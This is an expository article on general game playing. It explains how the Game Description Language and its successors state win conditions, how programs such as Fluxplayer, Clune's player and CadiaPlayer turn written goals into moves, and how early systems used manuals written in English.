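# General game playing as a test of whether AI systems can read goals from written rules

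## How general game playing works and how its rules state who wins

General game playing (GGP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games they have never seen, given only the rules at run time. Unlike a chess program, whose code contains decades of human chess knowledge, a general game player has no built-in knowledge of the game it is about to play. It might receive the rules of checkers on a cylindrical board and have a few minutes to analyse them before it has to move. All its information about the game, including what counts as winning, comes from those rules.

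The rules for winning should be considered separately from the other rules, because a player can make only legal moves and still misunderstand the object of the game. In giveaway checkers, the pieces move as in ordinary checkers, but the player who runs out of pieces or legal moves wins. Someone who missed that rule would play legally but try to reach a losing position. General game playing is one of the few fields in which researchers write goals down precisely enough to ask whether an AI system has understood them.

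### Why the rules arrive at the last minute

Jacques Pitrat, a French AI pioneer, wrote the first general game-playing program and described it in 1968. It handled chess-like games that differed in a limited set of rules. Barney Pell, then at Cambridge, made the argument behind the field's later competitions. In *METAGAME*, Pell (1992) objected that a chess program's wins prove little about the program, since its programmer may have done all the interesting analysis beforehand.

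Pell made the point with a thought experiment called the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher learns that the rules of an unspecified game will arrive soon. The researcher will have a fixed amount of time to write a program for it, and will be paid according to how many games the program wins or draws against strong players. If the game turns out to be chess, experts in computer game playing can recommend the latest version of Deep Thought, a leading chess machine of the day. For any other game they can recommend fast search, but search needs an evaluation function (a formula that scores unfinished positions), and somebody who understands the game has to write it. Pell thought learning programs were little better, because most of them improved by watching or playing opponents who were already good. For example, a passed pawn in chess is valuable because it may be promoted, but promotion takes a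 long run of careful moves that nobody makes by accident, so it will hardly ever happen when two unskilled programs play each other.

Pell's remedy was to test programs on games that did not exist when the programs were written. A public generator would produce new games from a known class, so researchers would know what kind of game to expect but not which one. In *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games*, Pell built such a generator, which randomly chooses the board size, the types of movement and the complexity of the pieces, within a class broad enough to include most of chess, shogi and checkers. In *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, Pell (1993) argued that strong play under these conditions is evidence that the program, rather than its designer, did the analysis.

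Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford launched the annual competition in 2005 alongside the main American AI conference, with a prize of $10,000, and it ran until 2016. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit it with renewing interest in general approaches to game playing. About ten to fifteen teams entered each year. An open preliminary round mixed one-player puzzles with games for two or more, and the best eight teams went on to a playoff in which pairs of programs typically played each other at three different games. The organisers composed and chose the games, an option Pell had liked less out of worry that human designers' inventiveness would cloud the results. Many of the games were twists on familiar ones, such as tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. In later years the winning program also played a human in a demonstration match.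 The human won the first of these matches, but no human had won another as of 2012.

A match begins when a central program, the game manager, sends each player its role, the rules in a formal language, and two time limits. The start clock limits the time for studying the rules, and the play clock limits the time for each move. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* gives five or ten minutes for the start clock and one minute for the play clock. If a player misses the deadline, the manager picks a legal move for it. Managers also commonly obfuscate the rules by replacing their words with nonsense words, so that nobody can write code that reacts to "pawn" or "king". Obfuscation changes the names (or the story) but not the structure of the game.

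This setup mainly tested how well programs played. They advanced by winning, and the rules were written in a language that states the goal explicitly, so nobody had to check whether a program had found the goal.

### States, trees and players

A state is everything that is true of a game at one moment, including the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and anything else that matters under the rules. A terminal state is one in which the game is over. The game tree contains every sequence of legal moves from the opening position to a terminal state, with an outcome at the end of each branch. Tic-tac-toe has roughly 5,000 distinct states. For chess, Genesereth and Björnsson cite a figure above 10^40, which is too many to search completely. The win condition is the part of the rules that defines which terminal states are good for which player, including ties and scores.

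Most successful general game players search large game trees with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program simulates many games from the current state to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and records each result. Later simulations favour the moves that did well in earlier ones, and when time runs out the program plays the move with the best record. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the competition three times this way. The method needs no knowledge of strategy, but it relies on the rules for the score at the end of every simulation. If that score is wrong, more search only makes the program better at reaching the wrong outcome.

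A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. To turn it into a game-playing agent, a surrounding program sends it the rules and the current state as text, takes a move from its reply, updates the game, and repeats. No part of this system has to store the win condition explicitly. Alternatively, the language model first writes a program that simulates the game, called a code world model, and a method such as MCTS uses that program to search for good moves. Researchers often grade a code world model by its transition accuracy, the share of sampled moves for which the simulated game gives the same result as the real one.

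### How the Game Description Language states a goal

The competition's organisers wrote their rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), a small logic language. GDL has no built-in notion of a board or a piece, or even of addition. It has eight keywords, which Schiffel and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information*, set out along these lines:

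| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `role(R)` | R is one of the players |
| `init(F)` | fact F holds at the start |
| `true(F)` | fact F holds now |
| `legal(R,M)` | player R may make move M now |
| `does(R,M)` | player R makes move M this turn |
| `next(F)` | fact F will hold after this turn |
| `terminal` | the game is over in this state |
| `goal(R,V)` | V is player R's score, should the game end here |

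V is the goal value, a score from 0 to 100. The keyword `distinct` tests whether two terms differ. The game's author defines everything else in the rules, so a player needs no knowledge beyond them.

The rules of tic-tac-toe show how the keywords are used together. Each rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The sign `:-` means "if", commas mean "and", and capital letters are variables.

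```
legal(P, mark(R,C))    :- true(control(P)), true(cell(R,C,b)).
next(cell(R,C,x))      :- does(xplayer, mark(R,C)).
next(control(oplayer)) :- true(control(xplayer)).
```

The player in control may mark any blank cell (`b`). If `xplayer` marks a cell, that cell then holds an x, and control goes to `oplayer` after `xplayer`'s turn. Other rules carry the old marks into the new state, since a fact disappears unless a `next` rule renews it. The rules also give the waiting player a do-nothing move, because in GDL all players formally move at once.

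None of this has any bearing yet on who wins. For that the author needs the idea of a line, and a test for whether the board still has room:

```
line(P) :- true(cell(R,1,P)), true(cell(R,2,P)), true(cell(R,3,P)).
line(P) :- true(cell(1,C,P)), true(cell(2,C,P)), true(cell(3,C,P)).
line(P) :- true(cell(3,3,P)), true(cell(2,2,P)), true(cell(1,1,P)).
line(P) :- true(cell(1,3,P)), true(cell(2,2,P)), true(cell(3,1,P)).
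open    :- true(cell(R,C,b)).
```

The four `line` rules cover rows, columns and the two diagonals. A line here is only a pattern. On the empty board `line(b)` is true several times over, since three blanks in a row fit the definition, and this does no harm because no other rule ever asks about lines of blanks. Lines start to matter in the rules for the end of the game:

```
terminal :- line(x).
terminal :- line(o).
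terminal :- not open.

goal(xplayer,100) :- line(x).
goal(xplayer, 50) :- not line(x), not line(o), not open.
goal(xplayer,  0) :- line(o).
goal(oplayer,100) :- line(o).
goal(oplayer, 50) :- not line(x), not line(o), not open.
goal(oplayer,  0) :- line(x).
```

Suppose the crosses stand on the diagonal (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and the noughts on (1,2) and (2,1). The third `line` rule gives `line(x)`, the first `terminal` rule then ends the game, and the goal rules give 100 to `xplayer` and 0 to `oplayer`. If `xplayer` completes a line with the ninth mark, the board is also full, so two of the `terminal` rules apply. The score is still 100 and 0, because the rule worth 50 requires that there be no line. While there is room on the board and no line of crosses or noughts, none of the six goal rules applies, so neither player has a score.

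Schiffel and Thielscher give the general definition. Write $G$ for the rules and $\sigma$ for a state, and let $\sigma^{true}$ be the list of its facts, each wrapped in the keyword `true`. Restrictions on how authors may use negation and recursion guarantee that $G$ and $\sigma^{true}$ together have exactly one standard model, $SM[G \cup \sigma^{true}]$, which is the set of everything that follows from them. The goal relation is then

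$$g = \{(r, v, \sigma) : \text{goal}(r,v) \in SM[G \cup \sigma^{true}]\}$$

and the terminal states are those for which `terminal` is in the same set. In plain terms: add the current facts to the rules, derive what follows, and read off the scores.

GDL forbids `terminal` and `goal` from depending on moves (`does`), so a win condition can depend only on the present state. If the player who takes the last stone from a pile wins, the state has to record who moved last. In a game with alternating turns, the `control` fact already provides this. If the player who captures more pieces wins, the rules have to include a counter and update it through `next`. Part of what a person would call the goal can therefore be in the rules for updating the state.

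The original GDL covers games without chance or hidden information. GDL-II extends it with a player who moves at random (`random`) and a keyword for what each player perceives (`sees`). Schiffel and Thielscher use GDL-II to describe the Monty Hall problem, in which a candidate picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the candidate may switch. The goal rule gives the candidate a score of 100 if the chosen door hides the car. The candidate can read this rule like any other, but in their description it never perceives enough to know what score it received.

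### Turning the goal upside down

Now exchange 100 and 0 in the goal rules and leave the two rules worth 50 alone:

```
goal(xplayer,  0) :- line(x).
goal(xplayer,100) :- line(o).
goal(oplayer,  0) :- line(o).
goal(oplayer,100) :- line(x).
```

The result is misère tic-tac-toe, in which the usual way to win, completing a line, loses the game instead. The edit changes only four numbers in a full description of about three dozen rules and facts. The starting position, legal moves, updates and terminal states stay the same.

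The game tree also has the same shape in both versions. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 complete games. In the ordinary version, `xplayer` wins 131,184 of them, `oplayer` wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. The misère version has the same games and the same draws, but every win becomes a loss. If `xplayer` has two crosses in a row with the third cell free, marking that cell wins the ordinary game and loses the misère one.

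The example shows that some common measurements reveal little about whether a system has read the goal correctly. A program that plays the misère version as if it were the ordinary game will still never make an illegal move. A code world model with the four numbers the wrong way round will have perfect transition accuracy if the comparison covers only the state after each move and not the scores.

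The goal rules are a small, separable part of the text, but they depend on other rules. The goal and terminal rules both use `line`, so deleting the two diagonal rules would change both the win condition and when the game stops, even if every rule containing `goal` stayed the same.

### What a well-formed game guarantees

GDL rules can be valid logic and still make an unworkable game, so the competition set two further requirements. Every game had to end after finitely many moves. It also had to be playable, meaning that every player has at least one legal move in every non-terminal state the players can reach. Chess would fail the second requirement if stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move, didn't end the game. Together, the requirements ensure that every match reaches a terminal state, where the goal rules apply.

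A game is weakly winnable if, for every player, some sequence of joint moves ends in a terminal state with the highest goal value for that player, even if this requires the other players' help. A game is strongly winnable if some player has a sequence of moves that reaches the highest goal value whatever the others do. All competition games had to be weakly winnable, and one-player games had to be strongly winnable. With no other players to help or interfere, the two definitions coincide for one-player games and mean that the puzzle has a solution. Tic-tac-toe is weakly winnable but not strongly winnable, since either player can prevent the other from winning.

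Weak winnability ensures that each player's goal can be reached. A description that promised a player 100 points for four in a row on a three-by-three board would fail the test. An unfair game can still pass, such as one in which one side can force a win and the other can win only if its opponent cooperates. The test also doesn't detect a goal that somebody has inverted by mistake. Misère tic-tac-toe, in which completing a line loses, is playable and weakly winnable, because two cooperating players can easily let `oplayer` fill the top row with noughts while the crosses stay out of line, which gives `xplayer` 100. Standard and misère tic-tac-toe both pass the formal checks, so the only way to find out which one is a mistake is to compare them with what the author meant.

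### Other ways of writing the end of a game

GDL is clean but slow, because a program has to run logical inference to make any move. Its game descriptions are also long, because authors have to define boards and arithmetic from scratch for each game. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) counts these drawbacks among the reasons the language lost popularity after its early success. GDL's successors are faster, and they also put the win condition in different places.

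Ludii, introduced by Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019), builds games out of ludemes, which are ready-made concepts such as "line" or "empty site". Its rules are divided into start, play and end sections. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) explains that the end rules determine both whether a state is terminal and what each player gets. In Ludii's *Writing .lud Descriptions*, the whole end section for tic-tac-toe is `(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))`. Changing `Win` to `Loss` produces the misère version, in which a player who completes a line loses. This is much easier to read than GDL, but the text contains less of the goal, because the meaning of `Line` depends on the code that implements it. The end section also doesn't mention a full board, so the draw that GDL spells out has to come from Ludii's defaults.

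Regular Boardgames, by Kowalski, Mika and colleagues (2019), describes the legal course of a game as a regular expression, a pattern that strings of elementary actions have to match. Play ends when no legal sequence of actions remains, and each player's score is the number then stored in that player's variable. Their example is Breakthrough, a game of pawns in which the first to reach the far row wins. After every move, the description sets the mover's variable to 100 and the opponent's to 0, then tests whether any square lies further forward. If there is none, play stops and the scores stand. Otherwise the opponent moves and overwrites them. A reader therefore has to infer the win condition by combining a score that is nearly always provisional with a test that doesn't mention scores. A player can also win by capturing every enemy pawn, although the description doesn't state this as a condition.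 The opponent then has no legal sequence of actions, so play ends and the capturer's 100 stands.

Regular Games, a recent system by Miernik and colleagues, replaces the expression with an automaton, a network of nodes joined by actions. The game ends when play reaches the node named `end`, and the outcome is the value of the variable `goals` at that moment. A person can find both names immediately, but has to trace the paths through the network to work out which positions lead to which values.

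All four languages are exact, and a computer can work out the scores of a finished game in any of them. They differ in how much of the goal they state explicitly. GDL is the most convenient for experiments that change only the goal, because it puts the goal in separate `goal` rules.

### Finding the goal and playing towards it

Goal extraction means working out the win condition from the text of the rules. Playing well towards that condition is a separate ability, and a system can have either without the other. Genesereth and Björnsson remark that having a formal description of a game is different from being able to play effectively with it. In GDL, any correct logic engine extracts the goal perfectly, whether the game is tic-tac-toe or chess and whether the program is strong or weak. The difference between the competition's winner and its last-placed entry came from everything after that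 step, such as search, speed, and heuristics built from the goal formulas.

The same goal can also be written in different ways. Thielscher proved in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* that every terminating game in the extended GDL corresponds to a standard game-theory tree, with the goal values as payoffs at the ends of the branches, and that GDL can describe any finite tree of that kind. Two descriptions with the same tree and the same outcomes are equivalent wordings of one game. Game theorists can mostly ignore the wording because they treat the tree as the game, but a general game player receives only the wording.

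When rules are written in ordinary language, someone has to interpret the goal before anyone can compute it. In a typical one-sentence version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns marking a cell, and the first to get three in a row wins. This doesn't specify whether columns and diagonals count as rows, or what happens when the board fills up. If the author adds that a full board is a draw, a line completed with the ninth mark is both a win and a draw, and the reader has to decide which rule takes priority. A GDL author has to settle all of these questions in advance, whereas readers of the English version usually settle them correctly without noticing, because they have played tic-tac-toe before.

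Knowing a game already helps only if its rules haven't changed. If the rules of tic-tac-toe are changed so that completing a line loses, a reader who goes by habit may come away with a misread goal, a win condition that differs from the one in the rules. Such a reader, on seeing two crosses in a row and a free third cell, will complete the line and lose. A careless player who understood the rules, or one who picks moves at random, might do the same, so a single lost game doesn't show which kind of player lost it. Anyone can open a GDL program and inspect the goal rules it runs on. A language model that has read the rules in English contains no such list, so researchers have to infer its win condition from what it writes and how it moves.

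## How game-playing programs turn a written goal into moves

The goal rules of a GDL game give exact scores for a finished game, but a player has to choose its moves before then. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the goal rules alone don't show whether to place the first cross in the centre or on an edge. In a small game, a program can solve this by searching every continuation to the end. In a large game, it has to stop early and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

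Barney Pell's program, Metagamer, faced an easier version of this problem. *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing* (Schiffel, 2011) lists the goals that Metagamer's games could have: leaving the opponent without moves, capturing all pieces of some type, reaching a certain square, or a choice among these. Pell could therefore write suitable measures in advance, such as a piece's distance from its target square. GDL allows almost any condition expressible in logic, so a program has to build its evaluation function after the rules arrive, usually within a few minutes. The early champions built theirs by analysing the rules, especially those for the goal. From 2007 onwards, the champions mostly did without an evaluation function and played out many simulated games instead.

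### Scoring a position by how much of the goal is true

Fluxplayer, from Dresden University of Technology, won the 2006 competition. It looks some moves ahead and scores each position where its search stops by how fully that position satisfies the goal formula. The scoring is based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1 (Schiffel and Thielscher, *Fluxplayer*, 2007).

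The calculation starts with atoms, which are single conditions such as "the centre cell holds a cross". An atom that is true in the position gets the value p, and one that is false gets 1 − p. "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x. "And" combines two values with a function called a t-norm, and "or" uses its dual, the t-conorm.

Setting p to 0.75 instead of 1 lets the score reflect partial progress toward a goal. Suppose a puzzle's goal is to have block a on block b, block b on block c, and block c on the table. The score is the product of the three conditions' values. If p is 1, each condition is worth 1 when fulfilled and 0 otherwise, so a player who has fulfilled two conditions scores 0, the same as a player who has fulfilled none. If p is 0.75, a fulfilled condition is worth 0.75 and an unfulfilled one 0.25. Two fulfilled conditions then give 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.141, and one gives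 about 0.047.

Multiplication fails on long goals. In Schiffel's example, the player can earn the same 100 points by stacking a thousand other blocks. Completing that stack would be worth 0.75 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero. A position that has met this goal could therefore score lower than one where the three-block stack is two-thirds done.

Fluxplayer therefore has a threshold t, between 0.5 and p, below which a true conjunction cannot fall:

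$$T(x,y)=\begin{cases}\max(T'(x,y),\,t) & \text{if } \min(x,y)>0.5\\ T'(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For T′ the program uses a t-norm from the Yager family:

$$T'(x,y)=1-\left((1-x)^q+(1-y)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

Each term 1 − x is how far a condition falls short of full truth, and q determines how the shortfalls add up. If q is very large, only the worst shortfall counts, and the score again distinguishes only true from false. The competition program used p = 0.75, t = 0.55 and q = 15 for every game, which Schiffel chose by hand. With these settings, a completed diagonal of crosses scores 0.731. The score falls to 0.250 with one cross missing, 0.215 with two missing and 0.193 with all three missing.

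Schiffel proved that a formula's value is at least t when the formula is true and at most 1 − t when it is false. So however rough the estimate is, a goal that has been met always gets a higher value than one that hasn't.

The program also has to decide whether it wants the game to end. For each goal value V that player r can receive, it computes

$$h(r,V,s)=\begin{cases}\text{eval}(\text{goal}(r,V)\lor\text{terminal},\,s) & \text{if goal}(r,V)\text{ holds in } s\\ \text{eval}(\text{goal}(r,V)\land\lnot\text{terminal},\,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

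where eval is the fuzzy value just described and s is the position. If the goal already holds, positions nearer the end of the game score higher. If it doesn't, they score lower, so the program avoids ending the game until it has what it came for. The final score is the average of these numbers, weighted by V. In tic-tac-toe the 100-point formula counts twice as much as the 50-point one, and the formula for losing counts for nothing, since its weight is 0.

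This takes milliseconds, even for complex games, and requires no practice matches. The method also adapts to a changed goal without help. In misère tic-tac-toe, where completing a line loses, the 100-point formula for `xplayer` describes a line of noughts, so the largest part of the score now measures how close the noughts are to a line.

### Two wordings, two scores

Because of the threshold, the result of Fluxplayer's "and" can depend on how an author groups the conditions, which is not true of ordinary "and". For example, suppose that p = 0.8, t = 0.75 and q = 2, and that a goal requires a, b and c, of which a and b are true and c is false.

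If the goal is written as "(a and b) and c", the program first combines the 0.8 for a with the 0.8 for b. The Yager formula gives 0.717, which the threshold raises to 0.75 because both conditions are true. Combining 0.75 with the 0.2 for c gives 0.162. If the goal is written as "a and (b and c)", the program first combines the 0.8 for b with the 0.2 for c, which gives 0.175. The threshold doesn't apply because c is false, and combining 0.175 with the 0.8 for a gives 0.151.

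A second position, in which b and c are true and a is false, shows why such a small difference can matter:

| Position | (a and b) and c | a and (b and c) |
|---|---|---|
| a and b true, c false | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| b and c true, a false | 0.151 | 0.162 |

The program rates the first position higher under one wording and the second higher under the other, even though both wordings describe the same goal. Without the threshold, all four scores would be 0.151.

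Schiffel and Thielscher themselves reported that formulas with the same meaning can receive different values. In practice, grouping made no difference. Schiffel later worked out that, with the competition settings, the threshold takes effect only in conjunctions of more than 6,746 conditions, and no competition game had a goal that long.

Wording could still affect the score in other ways. Stating the same condition twice doesn't change the logic, but it lowers the value of the unfulfilled condition from 0.250 to 0.215, as though two different conditions were unmet. Variables had a larger effect. In the GDL rules for tic-tac-toe, a single rule with a variable for the row number covers all three rows, while each diagonal has a separate rule that names its three cells. Fluxplayer treated any formula with such a variable as one atom, so a diagonal with two crosses earned partial credit, but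 a row with two crosses scored no higher than a row with none. Writing out each row and column separately would have produced a different evaluation function for the same game.

Later versions tried to write out these cases automatically. This can fail if it takes too long or the formula gets too big, and the program then goes back to treating the part with variables as a single atom, according to another overview, *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing* (Haufe, Michulke and colleagues, 2010). In Pentago, for example, players try to get five marks in a line on a six-by-six board, and the GDL rule for a row contains 21 variables. In *Neural Networks for State Evaluation in General Game Playing*, Michulke and Thielscher calculated that filling in every value would produce at least 3^21 versions of the rule, or about ten billion. They used the links between the variables to cut these down to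 the twelve rows of five that the board has.

### Counting and measuring distance

True-or-false atoms are a poor measure of progress when the goal is to reach a place or an amount. In a race where a piece has to reach square 10, the atom "the piece is on square 10" is false whether the piece is on square 1 or square 9, so the basic formula gives both positions the same score.

Fluxplayer improves on this by looking for order in the rules. Since GDL has no built-in numbers, a game's rules have to define 2 as following 1, 3 as following 2, and so on. The program tests every two-place relation in the rules for the logical properties of such a sequence. When it finds one, it can replace the fixed value of a false atom with (1 − t)(1 − δ), where δ is the remaining distance as a fraction of the sequence's length. On the ten-square track, a piece on square 3 is worth 0.135 and one on square 9 is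 worth 0.405. In checkers, if the goal is to leave black with no pieces, the same method gives white credit for each black piece removed. In Othello, where the player with more pieces wins, it favours a lead of 20 to 10 over a lead of 16 to 14.

Schiffel warns against taking words like "board" and "quantity" too literally. The program classifies the piece's location on the race track as a quantity, although the game's author meant it as a place. It classifies a pile of blocks as a one-dimensional board because each block lies directly on at most one other. The measure works in both cases because it requires only an order and a way to tell coordinates from contents.

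### What 400 competition matches revealed

To find out which parts of the method helped, Schiffel and Thielscher analyzed results from the 2006 competition, which had more than 400 matches, with each player taking part in more than 70. They sorted the games by seven properties and compared Fluxplayer's score in each group with its overall average and with the average of the six best players.

Fluxplayer did better than its own average in games with a concrete goal, meaning one fixed list of facts, such as a sliding-tile puzzle in which every tile has a required place. It also did better in games that gave part of the score for reaching part of the goal, and in games whose goal involved a quantity, where it scored over 50% more than its opponents. It scored slightly below its average in games with distances, which Schiffel attributed to many of them being so easy that everyone played well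 and drew. Fluxplayer also scored below its average when players had twenty or more moves to choose from, though still well ahead of its opponents.

Fluxplayer did poorly in games with what the analysis calls nondescript goals. In the solitaire game Peg, the stated goal is to have no pegs left. Fluxplayer had this win condition right but couldn't use it to tell good moves from bad ones, because each move removes exactly one peg and all positions after the same number of moves have the same number of pegs. To win, the player has to avoid getting stuck, which the goal rule doesn't mention.

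This evidence is useful, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Many games had several of the seven properties at once, and nobody replayed the matches with parts of the evaluation function switched off, so the 50% lead in games with quantities may partly reflect other things those games had in common.

Haufe and colleagues name two further weaknesses. The method assumes that a player can change each fact independently of the others, which is often roughly true but sometimes badly wrong. It also gives all parts of a formula equal importance, because fuzzy logic has no natural way of weighting them. Michulke and Thielscher addressed the weighting problem by converting the goal formula into a neural network, which could evaluate positions immediately and then learn from finished matches. In Pentago, looking only one move ahead, the network took 43% of the points against Fluxplayer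 before learning and 74% after. With five seconds per move, learning raised its share only from 52% to 55%. In a three-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe with the same time limit, learning lowered its share from 61% to 55%.

### Evaluation functions that used less of the goal

A University of Texas program, described by Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (2006), built its evaluation function without using the goal. It searched the rules for typical patterns, which it recognised by their structure because the competition scrambled all names. A sequence of numbers, for example, might arrive as `(tcsh pico cpio)`, `(tcsh cpio grep)` and so on. The program then looked for boards, pieces and quantities, and checked its guesses by playing random games against itself. It used the results to produce features such as the coordinates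 of each piece, the distances between pieces, and the number of markers of each kind.

None of these features shows what a player should want. Having many pieces is good in checkers and bad in giveaway checkers, where the player who runs out of pieces or moves wins. The Texas program ran searches on several computers at once, each trying to make one feature as large or as small as possible, and chose the move by majority vote. Schiffel and Thielscher objected that choosing a feature that actually leads to the goal remained an open problem. The program still used the goal rules to score any finished games its search reached and to identify teammates, counting another player as one only if the two always received the same score.

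James Clune's program won the first competition in 2005 and came second in 2006. It also began with features found in the rules, but then checked them against the goal. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) explains the check using cylinder checkers, in which the left and right edges of the board join and the final score depends on the difference in pieces. The program creates two positions that are identical except for, say, an extra red piece in one. It then uses the goal rules to compare red's score in the two positions, as if the game had just ended. If the extra piece raises the score, the feature gets a positive weight. If the score stays the same, the program drops the feature from its estimate of the payoff. If the goal were reversed, the same check would produce a negative weight.

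Clune also wanted features to be stable, which means that they change gradually from one move to the next. The full evaluation function treats the game as a lottery:

$$v = T P + (1-T)\left((50+50C)\,S_C + S_P P\right)$$

P is the estimated payoff, C is control (how many more moves the player has than the opponent, on a scale from −1 to 1), and T is the estimated chance that the game is over. S_P and S_C are weights that depend on how stable P and C are. For red in cylinder checkers, ten minutes of analysis produced P = 50 + 10 × (red pieces − black pieces), which matches the goal well. S_P was 0.341 and S_C was 0.659.

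Control was meant to matter most in the opening and payoff in the endgame, but this hardly happens in cylinder checkers. The game lasts at most fifty moves, and with one move left the formula gives a T of only 0.081. Control still makes up about 61% of the evaluation at that point. The program had found the right goal in this game but gave it the smaller share of the score. Świechowski and Mańdziuk (2013) point out in *Self-Adaptation of Playing Strategies in General Game Playing* that the method found no stable features for some other games.

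### Better distances and a worse player

The early programs measured distance by counting squares, regardless of which piece was moving. In *Distance Features for General Game Playing Agents*, Michulke and Schiffel give the example of getting from a2 to c2 on a chessboard: a rook needs one move, a king needs two, and a pawn can never get there.

The remedy was to derive distances from the rules for updating the state. The program draws a graph with a node for every fact that can be true in the game. For each way a fact can become true, it draws an arrow to that fact from one of the facts that had to be true just before. Making a fact true takes at least as many moves as there are arrows on the shortest path to it. In tic-tac-toe, a path leads from a blank cell to a cell with a cross, but none leads there from a cell with a nought. The older evaluation gave the same value to a row with two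 crosses and a blank as to a row with two crosses and a nought. The new one gave the second row 0 because the nought blocks it.

Michulke and Schiffel tested Fluxplayer with the new distances against the version that had come fourth in the 2010 championship, running about a hundred matches in each of 19 games. Neither version was better overall. The new distances helped in complicated games but took longer to compute, and the extra computing time accounted for three of the four games in which the new version did worse.

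The fourth was a version of Breakthrough, the pawn race, in which the player who reaches the far side first loses. The new version of the program lost because its distances were more accurate. It played to maximize the length of its shortest route to the far side, so it let the opponent capture its most advanced pawns. But a player survives in this game by having enough harmless moves left, and with few pawns remaining, the program soon had to advance them and lose. It had the correct goal, but it followed an unsuitable strategy more precisely than its opponent, which used the same one.

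### The turn to simulation

CadiaPlayer won with Monte Carlo tree search in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and Ary, which used the same method, won in 2009 and 2010. These programs don't need an evaluation function because they take the goal value at the end of each simulated game and credit it to every position along the way.

In the most common form of the method, the program picks the move a in position s that has the highest value of

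$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Q(s,a) is the average score of the simulations that made move a in position s, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times the program tried the move there. The second term is large for moves the program has rarely tried. The constant C, which is unrelated to Clune's measure of control, determines how much the program explores.

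This expression contains only the scores that result from the goal formula, not the formula itself. Any two equivalent wordings give every finished game the same score, so grouping, repetition and variables don't affect how the program values a move. Wording can still affect speed, because the program has to apply the rules at every step and a clumsy description leaves time for fewer simulations.

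Random simulations provide little guidance when wins are rare. Take a puzzle in which each of twenty moves offers four options, and only one sequence earns 100 points while all others earn 0. A random simulation finds that sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until then, every move's average score is zero, so the program has no reason to prefer one move to another. According to Schiffel, when a puzzle scores only 0 or 100, any search without a heuristic can solve it only by chance. If the rules award points for partial success, those points can guide the simulations. Fluxplayer's formula, by contrast, gives some credit for each fulfilled condition even if the rules award no points for it.

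Games against opponents cause other problems for simulation. Świechowski and Mańdziuk note that in many games a program must run thousands or millions of simulations before they bring any visible improvement, especially where players can move back and forth without bringing the game closer to its end. Simulation can also make a program too optimistic, because a simulated opponent makes mistakes that a real one wouldn't.

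Finnsson and Björnsson, who created CadiaPlayer, responded by making its simulations less random. Many rival programs relied on running simulations on many machines at once, but they concentrated on having the program learn during the match which moves to try. One widely used technique, the history heuristic, records the average result of each move regardless of the position and prefers moves with a good record.

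### Bringing the goal formula back

Some researchers also used the written goal to guide the simulations. Świechowski and Mańdziuk's MINI-Player, which reached the final phase of the 2012 competition, switches between six strategies. One of them, Approximate Goal Evaluation, ranks moves by how much of the rule for the highest goal value they fulfil. A fulfilled condition counts as 1 and an unfulfilled one as 0. The program averages the scores of the conditions within a rule, and when several rules lead to the same conclusion, it uses the highest score.

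This worked better when the player followed the strategy for most of its simulated moves rather than all of them. In tests on checkers, a player that followed the strategy for 75% of its simulated moves and otherwise moved at random scored 79 against plain Monte Carlo tree search. When it followed the strategy for all of them, its score fell to 56.

MINI-Player also reuses the goal formula, so its scores depend on how the goal is worded, more strongly than Fluxplayer's do. Suppose again that the goal requires a, b and c, and that the game's author has put a and b into a helper rule. If only c is missing, the helper rule is worth 1 and the goal (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. If only a is missing, the helper rule is worth 0.5 and the goal 0.75. If the helper rule contains b and c instead, the two goal scores swap. With all three conditions in one rule, both positions score 0.667. The damage is limited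 because MINI-Player tracks how well each strategy does in the current game and uses the weak ones less. Walędzik and Mańdziuk (2014), in *An Automatically-Generated Evaluation Function in General Game Playing*, also combined simulation with an evaluation function built from the rules, and found that the combination did well against a plain simulation player.

### Winning without reading

Two decades of work, from Metagamer in 1993 to these combined programs, showed that general methods can pursue a goal in a game no programmer has prepared for, even when every name in the rules is scrambled. These successes are weaker evidence that a system has understood the goal than they appear, because any correct logic engine can apply a GDL goal without error.

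Schiffel says that simulation players treat the rules as a black box that supplies legal moves, next positions and final scores. CadiaPlayer, one of these players, would work exactly as before if someone replaced the goal rules in its copy of the game with a service that returned the same scores just as fast. Its method doesn't need to represent a line, a capture or a checkmate as something to aim for.

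Fluxplayer worked with the content of the goal, so its moves could change with the wording. Two equivalent wordings could lead to different estimates for unfinished positions, but the exact goal test gives the same answer for both, so the inconsistency cannot mean that Fluxplayer took a different goal from each. Researchers can be sure of this because the program keeps the test and the estimate apart, and they can inspect each one. In a language model, the same inconsistency might suggest that it had taken two different goals from equivalent texts.

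## Turning rules in ordinary language into a formal win condition

CadiaPlayer, Fluxplayer and competing programs were given the goal in formal logic. Before language models, few programs were designed to work out a goal from English. Those that read English mostly used it for advice on how to play, or to fill in missing parts of a goal their designers had already built in.

### Programs that read manuals and took instruction

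In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2011), Branavan, Silver and Barzilay gave a simulation-based player the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II. At each turn, the program picked a sentence that seemed relevant to the current position and used it to help rate the possible moves. It used the scores of simulated games to learn which sentences to rely on. It beat the game's built-in opponent much more often with the manual than without it. But the manual supplied only hints, such as where to found a city. The program's goal was a score calculated by the game software, and it would have pursued the same score without the manual.

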